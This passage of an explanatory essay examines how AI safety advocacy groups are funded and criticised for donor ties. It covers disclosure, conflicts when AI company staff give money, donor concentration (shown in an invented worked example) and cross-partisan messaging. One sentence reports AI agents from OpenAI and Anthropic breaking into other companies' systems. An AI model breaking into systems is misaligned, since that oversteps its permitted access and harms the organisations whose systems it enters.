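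Members can be useful as messengers even when they give little money. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk about AI in their own communities, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A mother who speaks to her own senator's staff is much harder to connect to Moskovitz than a Washington nonprofit. Pastors have a similar advantage. But the movement has few such people so far. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men.

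Members also want a say in what a group campaigns for. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a popular movement would drop extinction risk for more popular causes, such as bans on data centres, and would damage the field's reputation for expertise. Alexander McCoy, then at Humans First, answered that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organised groups of voters will shape the result. The November ballot measures partly support both men, since huge numbers of people voted against data centres and none of those votes was about testing models.

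### A worked example

In an invented example, an advocacy group spends $10 million a year. A foundation gives it $5 million, a pooled fund gives $3 million, and 20,000 members pay $100 each. The largest funder seems to supply half the budget.

When the money is traced one step further back, one Democratic donor provides $6.5 million, or 65% of the budget. That donor supplied all of the foundation's money and half of the pooled fund's $3 million. A Republican supplied $500,000 of the fund's money, and an engineer with no party supplied $1 million. Among the members, Democrats pay $1 million, Republicans $400,000 and people with no party $600,000.

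Suppose the group replaces $2 million of the foundation's money with either a gift from a new Republican donor or dues from 20,000 new members whose politics match those of existing members.

| Share of the budget | Before | New Republican donor | New members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest donor | 65% | 45% | 45% |
| Two largest donors | 75% | 65% | 55% |
| All Democrats | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| All Republicans | 9% | 29% | 13% |
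| People with no party | 16% | 16% | 22% |

Adding a Republican donor or adding new members would reduce the group's dependence on its largest donor by the same amount. The Republican donor would do more for the party balance, but a critic could still say that two rich people pay for most of the group's work. New members would do more to address that criticism, but less to address the complaint that the group is partisan. Changing the group's name would not change any of these figures.

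Refusing money can make some of the figures worse. If the engineer works for an AI company and the group turns down his $1 million, its budget shrinks to $9 million and the Democratic donor's share rises to 72%.

### Naming every donor

An outsider could do this calculation only if the foundation, the fund and the group all named their donors. The newsletter Transformer is a good example of voluntary disclosure. Its article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder where it discusses Coefficient, and does the same for two other donors to Transformer's publisher. Readers don't have to search a filing to learn about the funding, and a critic can't present it as a discovery.

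Disclosure probably makes a group less persuasive at first. In the experiments on attack advertisements, unknown groups lost their advantage over candidates once people learned who their donors were. Disclosure may also drive away donors who want privacy. But those experiments didn't compare a group that names its own donors with one whose opponents expose them. Humans First's experience suggests that exposure is worse. The group wouldn't reveal the size of a loan, so critics could keep guessing about it.

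### When AI company staff become the donors

Most of the money for AI safety may soon come from the people who build AI. Transformer estimated in March 2026 that the 80% pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders was worth $37.8 billion. The Bull Moose Project later counted the same sum as committed. The Associated Press reported that the pledge was worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's public listing in November. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and the company matches their gifts of stock.

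Much of this money may never reach charities. The founders' pledge isn't legally binding, share prices can fall, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. OpenAI has delayed its own listing. Even so, a small part of the money would greatly increase the field's funding. If the founders gave away a tenth of the pledged sum each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year from them, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit to it in 2026.

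There is a good case for taking money from AI company employees. Berger told Smith that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, would not exist without philanthropy. More donors would also make the field less dependent on Moskovitz. Employees know the technology, and they don't always share their employers' politics. Many OpenAI workers gave to the side their company's leaders opposed, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026). Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry.

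The case against rests on incentives. If a damaging safety report cut Anthropic's share price by 5%, an employee with $20 million in shares would lose $1 million. He might still fund the group that wrote the report, but its director would have reason to doubt it. Groups that want to halt AI development would probably receive less than groups whose work helps the company look responsible, even if no donor asked for a favourable finding. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, adds that money for outside scrutiny of AI companies would rise and fall with those companies' valuations. A crash could therefore force watchdog groups to close just as struggling companies were tempted to cut corners.

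Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations to such reviewers.

Some groups already limit whose money they accept. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with on major risk decisions. It told Transformer that it had turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, also refuses gifts from ordinary employees of frontier AI companies. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. As of March, the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from AI companies' employees.

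These rules are easier to enforce on direct gifts than on money that passes through a fund. Coefficient invites wealthy donors to join its funds, so a group that refuses a cheque from an Anthropic engineer might receive the same engineer's money in a Coefficient grant. Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares now belong to a nonprofit they haven't named. A group that took its refusal policy seriously would have to ask each funder where the money came from.

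Groups that judge particular companies most need to be independent, so they have the strongest reason to refuse money from donors who hold shares in AI companies. A group that trains students can accept it with less risk. For groups in between, donors could sell their shares first and commit several years of funding at once, so that neither the share price nor an unwelcome report would affect the next year's budget.

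### Public and university money

Government funding would remove the donors but give the president more control. In April 2026 the Commerce Department had begun to bring in Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It then gave the job to Chris Fall, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The department didn't publicly attribute the change to Burns's work at Anthropic, though it came about two months after Trump attacked the company. Berger also says government AI institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

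Universities offer more protection, because a funder can't dismiss a tenured professor. But they don't necessarily change who pays. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy.

### Opponents on the same side

When Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke at the same event in September 2026, people in either party could see someone they trusted asking for stronger oversight of AI. Nobody seems to have measured whether the event changed any minds. The drawback was that it needed an organiser, the Future of Life Institute, whose funding critics could trace.

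Political opponents can also make the same argument separately. The Jerusalem Post reported that after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems that summer, Democrats and Bannon both blamed Trump's ties to the technology industry for the weak federal response. When opponents agree independently, critics have no shared funder to point to. But safety groups can't arrange such agreement without creating the link they want to avoid, and people who agree in blaming Trump may not support the same bill.

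AI executives could also say less. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety*, a forum post, argues that people distrust warnings of extinction because they hear them mostly from men who keep building AI. In the Engagious dial tests, conservatives responded better to a script that left the executives out, which fits this argument, but the script changed in other ways too. Advocates can leave Altman and Amodei out of their own advertisements but can't stop reporters from quoting the two men. An executive's admission that his product is dangerous is also useful evidence.

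### Will opponents always find another link?

Pessimists think that none of these remedies can work, because the field has so few people and funders that critics can always find a connection. Humans First became a purely conservative group, and its critics grew, if anything, more hostile. The Bull Moose Project treated Republican lobbyists as cover. A conservative Massachusetts website reported that Anthropic employees had donated over $64,000 to state campaigns, as legislators were weighing AI safety rules (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*).

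The ChatGPT experiment is the pessimists' best evidence. In it, a partisan label alone caused most of the damage. If that is true more generally, critics may not need a link, and a group's careful work on its donor list will make little difference to people who never see the list.

The reply to the pessimists is that advocates need the support of only a few Republican senators and don't have to silence their critics. Those senators' staff have time to check an accusation, and can tell a donor who supplies 65% of a group's budget from one who once lent it some money. A weak link to a donor is also easier to answer than a strong one, and the chatbot kept about 72% of its persuasive effect even after the harshest warning. The pessimists are probably right about hostile accounts on X, but nobody has tested whether they are right about Senate offices.

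Some remedies are also worth adopting even if no critic responds to them. When METR turns down money from an executive at a company whose models it tests, its results become more trustworthy to anyone who relies on them, including that company. Coefficient's name change has no comparable benefit.
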